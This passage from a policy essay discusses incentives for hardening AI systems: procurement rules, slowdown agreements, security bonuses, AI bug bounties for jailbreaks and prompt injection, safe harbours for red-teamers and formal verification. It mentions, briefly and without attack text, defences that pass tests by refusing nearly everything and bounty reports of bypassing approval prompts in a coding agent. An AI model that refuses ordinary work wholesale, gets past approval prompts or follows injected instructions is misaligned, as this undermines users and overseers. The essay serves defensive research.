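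The US government already uses its purchasing power to set security requirements for cloud services. A provider that wants to sell to federal agencies must meet requirements that depend on how much harm a breach could do, undergo an outside assessment and accept regular scans. The government can withdraw its approval if the provider's security declines. Defence contractors face similar demands, and after audits in 2019 the Defense Department began requiring independent assessments for many contracts.

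Mitch and colleagues suggest extending the cloud scheme to AI developers. The government could start doing this through federal purchasing policy, whereas mandatory standards would need a new law. But labs would weigh the cost of meeting the requirements against what they earn from the government. A lab that makes $50 million a year in profit on federal contracts will not spend $80 million a year on security to keep them, unless that security also wins other customers. Some labs might therefore give up federal work if the requirements were very strict.

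Slow approval can also lead buyers to bypass the process. When the cloud scheme fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services, much as employees turn to shadow AI when their security team takes too long.

Small customers can benefit from a large buyer's demands if the vendor improves a model that it sells to everyone. Suppose making the model more resistant to prompt injection costs $3 million. A thousand small firms that each pay $1,500 a year can't justify that expense between them, but a bank with a $20 million contract might insist on it. The small firms would then get the improvement free. This partly solves the problem of separate bargaining in Tsoy's model.

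The small firms gain nothing if the bank asks for a separate server, its own logs or a right to compensation. They may be worse off if the vendor's engineers spend their time on the bank's private version. Governments could avoid this by asking for changes to the standard product and publishing the test results, so a small firm can choose an agent that passed.

### Agreements to slow down

Rules could also give companies time to work on security by making competitors wait together. In the earlier example of email agents, a month's delay cost a company $8 million if it waited alone but $3 million if all its competitors waited too.

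In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside labs, and government power to block risky training. The evaluators inside a lab could check that it uses the waiting time to secure its research systems, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

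A month earlier, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release. The threshold was an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Such a rule would seldom affect ordinary product security, because an agent that leaks thousands of mailboxes could do a lot of harm and stay well below that threshold.

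David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Anthropic could gain from the plan because it already tests its models heavily and publishes much of what it finds, so mandatory testing might cost it less than it would cost a new rival. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which is a strange request if the aim is only to hold back others. How much the rules would protect Anthropic depends largely on which developers they cover. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs would protect it from few start-ups, while one that requires every developer to host evaluators could protect it from many.

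Voluntary agreements are easier to reach than binding rules, but weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A lab that signs therefore has little assurance that its main rivals will bear the same costs.

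### Box-ticking, small firms and foreign rivals

A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can lead companies to complete a checklist and assume they are secure. Delve's customers allegedly bought the paperwork without the security. The danger is greater for AI, since a list of approved defences can be out of date within a year. Rules could instead set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, but inspectors would then need the time and expertise to judge whether each plan is good enough.

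Regulators could combine the two approaches. They could prescribe precautions that are well understood and easy to check, such as multifactor login, access controls and narrow permissions for agents. For prompt injection, they could require an independent team to attack each major version with new methods and publish how often the attacks succeed. Vendors could still prepare for the test, but writing a policy document wouldn't be enough to pass it.

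Security rules can keep small firms out of a market, because much of the work of compliance is the same for a firm of any size. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million and 0.005% for a lab that earns $20 billion. In earlier research, many firms with fewer than 50 employees said that security rules kept them out of defence work. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by requiring published plans only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold works for protecting model weights, since small firms seldom hold frontier models, but it works less well for agents, because a small firm that builds on a lab's model may decide which mailboxes and payment accounts the agent can reach. A short list of basic precautions would burden such a firm less than a full audit.

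Poor security can help foreign rivals catch up, a risk to weigh against the argument that strict rules slow domestic labs while labs in China carry on. Suppose a US lab is six months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor, and strict security would shorten that lead by one month but prevent the competitor from stealing the lab's weights and catching up completely. Strict security would then preserve a longer lead on average if the chance of theft without it is greater than one in six. If the chance is lower, the lab would keep a longer lead on average by taking the risk, although the public might still prefer the security.

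This calculation favours rules that protect weights and research methods. It is less useful for judging product rules, which don't stop a foreign lab from copying a model's abilities by distillation. But product rules don't necessarily favour foreign companies in the market they cover. The EU's two laws apply to anyone who sells AI products there, so a Chinese company has to meet the same requirements as an American or European one.

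## What would reward researchers and engineers for hardening?

Rules and contracts pressure companies, but engineers and researchers also respond to their own pay and their prospects for promotion and publication. Most rewards for security work now go to people who report flaws, and few go to people who remove their causes. AI is also making some kinds of hardening much cheaper. For ordinary software, this may matter as much as any reward, but it does little to address prompt injection.

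### Bonuses for safer code

In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The students worked in 14 teams, and each team built a multiplayer Android game with an app and a server. Bonus points could raise a student's final mark by a full grade. Eight teams could earn them for better results from programs that scan code for security issues, and the other six for better general code quality. All the teams received both kinds of scan results, so the two groups had the same information while earning points for different things.

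The teams rewarded for security had a median of 5 security issues per 100 lines of code, compared with 8 for the other teams. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not after the researchers controlled for whether the code belonged to an app or a server.

The researchers also assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each bonus, and the classes had partly different teachers. Their figures imply that the security group's servers already had about 69% fewer issues at the first assessment, before anyone could earn a bonus. Students knew by then that a bonus was coming, so the security group may have been careful from the start, but the groups may have differed anyway.

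Results at a company could be weaker or stronger. The students had no formal security training, so they probably made many mistakes that were easy to fix. Nobody checked whether attackers could have exploited the issues. Scanners like these also can't detect whether an AI model will follow hidden instructions.

The bonus was also easy to game. In each round, a team could earn

10 × (1 − new issues per line ÷ old issues per line)

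points, or nothing if the number of issues per line rose. A team that went from 8 issues per 100 lines to 4 earned 5 points, while a team that had 2 throughout earned none. A team could therefore plant flaws early and remove them later, or dilute them with harmless code. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious planting, but they hadn't told the students the formula. A company would probably have to tell its staff how their bonuses worked.

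After state-backed hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft decided in 2024 to base a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity. The effect of this change is hard to isolate because Microsoft changed much of its security work at the same time.

A bonus for having few incidents would give staff a reason not to look for them. A lab could instead have an independent team attack each product and reward the engineers if the product stays hard to break for a year. Promotion committees could credit hardening work that is easy to check, such as reducing the number of people who can copy model weights.

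### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties for AI have grown. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised that to $25,000, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of its biology safety questions.

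Researchers can earn less for finding flaws that let an attacker harm another user. In March, OpenAI (2026) started a bounty for problems such as prompt injection. It pays up to $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, SecurityWeek reports. Bonuses can raise that to $30,000, the top reward given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

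Companies exclude most ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) give Google's reasons: a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, duplicate reports are hard to identify, and there may be infinitely many jailbreaks.

OpenAI's bounty covers prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule makes reports practical to check. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed within five tries. They would need about 345 tries to have the same chance with an attack that works 1% of the time. But someone who discovers an attack that works 10% of the time would earn nothing, even though it could do a lot of damage if sent widely.

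Anthropic also runs a bounty for flaws in its code and infrastructure. It excludes social engineering (tricking staff) and dependency hijacking, in which attackers take over outside software that a product relies on. Companies have good reason not to invite strangers to trick their employees, but these exclusions mean that bounties don't cover methods like those used in the Binance theft and LiteLLM's March breach.

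Bounties also pay researchers for finding flaws but not for removing their causes. Suppose a researcher knows a family of related prompt injections and earns $5,000 for each of 20 reports a year. If the researcher developed a defence that stopped the whole family, they would earn nothing for it from the bounty and lose $100,000 a year in income. The company would save $100,000 a year in bounties, which is not enough to justify a $3 million research project.

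Anthropic pays a single bounty for all flaws with the same underlying cause. This stops people from splitting one discovery into many reports, but it offers no extra reward for removing the cause. In May 2026, Anthropic's staff were working on a broader fix for bypasses of the approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the company warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. OpenAI comes a little closer to paying for repairs, because researchers must recommend some to earn its top reward.

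Google's AI bounty received over 140 reports in its first year and paid just over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to act, so Google paid roughly $2,100 per improvement. That is cheap for Google, but far too little to support someone who works on defences full time.

Researchers and companies can both abuse a bug bounty. Researchers can flood a company with plausible reports written by AI, so Anthropic requires a working demonstration. A company can falsely call a report a duplicate, then fix the flaw without paying. An outside referee for disputes would make it harder for companies to do this.

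### Protecting outside testers

Terms of service often forbid the attacks that outside testers need to try, so testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, or the company could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

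The proposal draws on the researchers' experience and informal talks with colleagues, not on a survey. The researchers describe people who chose to study milder risks because they feared the company's reaction, or who shared findings only with close contacts.

AI developers have only partly adopted protections for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer had comprehensive ones. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of service for them, and to support them if a third party sues. The announcement named no adopters.

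Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research into security flaws, but it alone decides what counts as good faith, and the promise is part of a bug bounty program that excludes jailbreaks. Google's policy on prohibited uses makes exceptions for scientific and educational work. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or suspend their accounts.

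Companies also differ on when testers may publish. In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. Google asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control what researchers publish, an approach Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic asks people who find security flaws to wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and sets no deadline for giving it. Participants in its jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks. Secrecy makes sense for prompts that reveal how to make a biological weapon, but it can also prevent a researcher from publishing and leave other companies without a warning.

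A criminal can pose as a researcher, and a company can accuse a critic of bad faith. HackerOne tells both sides in a dispute to refer to common best practice in security research, but an independent panel would be harder for either side to manipulate.

### Paying for defences that last

Safe harbours and bounties mainly help people who attack systems, and they already publish more easily than people who defend them. Journals could change this by accepting a defence paper based on its plan for attacking the defence, before anyone knows whether the defence works. Psychology journals publish papers accepted this way, called registered reports. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. If AI security journals did the same, researchers would no longer lose a publication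 by testing a defence properly. They could still propose a weak test, so reviewers should include people who are good at breaking defences. A separate track for defences or replications would be simpler to start, but hiring committees might value it less.

Shared testing would help researchers who can't attack their own defences well. In 2024 the machine-learning security conference SaTML held a contest in which teams built defences to keep a language model from revealing a secret, then attacked each other's. Attackers got past every defence at least once. A permanent team could attack each promising new defence in the same way. If a test cost $50,000, 40 tests a year would cost $2 million, about 3% of the annual pay Meta reportedly offered one researcher. A defence could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything, so testers would also have to check that the model still does ordinary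 work.

Prizes can attract new ideas, but the winning defence may not last. In 2012 Microsoft awarded Vasilis Pappas $200,000 for kBouncer, a defence against attacks that reuse pieces of a program's own code. Two years later Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a way around it. A sponsor could hold back half the prize until the defence has survived several years of attacks by paid testers, though that would deter people who need the money sooner.

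DARPA, the US defence research agency, rewarded repairs directly in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The winning team received $4 million. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence of useful work because teams can tune their systems to the kinds of flaws organisers plant.

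Public grants suit work that leads to neither papers nor prizes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends funding security work on small, widely used programs, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the safer versions. Google has also planned grants for research on jailbreaks, which its bounty excluded. Applicants may relabel work they were going to do anyway, so a funder could hold back part of a grant until a major user adopts the result.

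### When hardening gets cheaper

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets a stated requirement. It used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

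The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many different inputs to see whether it crashes. They can try only some of the possible inputs. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash or memory error, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had pointed out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof.

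Cheaper hardening changes how much security a company buys. In the earlier example, the company with the email agent spent $1 million on hardening and accepted a 20% chance of a breach. Suppose each dollar now bought as much hardening as four dollars did before.

| | Old cost | A quarter of the old cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company's spending on hardening | $1 million | $0.75 million |
| Breach probability | 0.20 | 0.10 |
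| Total expected cost to everyone | $19 million | $9.75 million |
| Lowest possible total | $11 million | $5.75 million |

The company spends less and is still safer. The total cost falls below $11 million, which was the lowest possible at the old price, even with perfect incentives. But the incentive problem remains, because the company still accepts a breach probability three times as high as would be best for everyone. Attackers can use AI too. If that doubled the initial chance of a breach to 80%, the company would spend about $1.2 million and the breach probability would be 14%.

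Proofs could also make hardening more rewarding. An engineer who proves that a program cannot crash can show that result immediately, without waiting years to show that no breaches occurred. A customer can verify the proof with a proof checker, without trusting the vendor or an auditor.

The customer still has to understand what the vendor proved, because a vendor could advertise a valid proof of something trivial. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right requirement and modelling the system correctly. Claude's proofs cover single-threaded programs on a model of RISC-V, a much less common chip design than x86, which most servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for an x86 program.

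A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as showing one customer's mail to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proofs that a program won't crash don't rule them out either.

Many AI security problems are harder to solve with proofs. Nobody knows how to write a precise requirement that a model should follow its user and ignore a stranger's hidden instructions, so Claude has no requirement to prove. Proofs about code also don't stop an employee from copying model weights, a rival from distilling a model through ordinary queries, or an attacker from using a key that someone published by accident.

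Engineers could still limit what a hijacked model can do. The wrapper that runs an email agent's tools is ordinary software, so they could try to prove that it never sends mail outside the company, whatever the model writes. Someone would first have to choose that restriction and accept that the agent could no longer answer customers.
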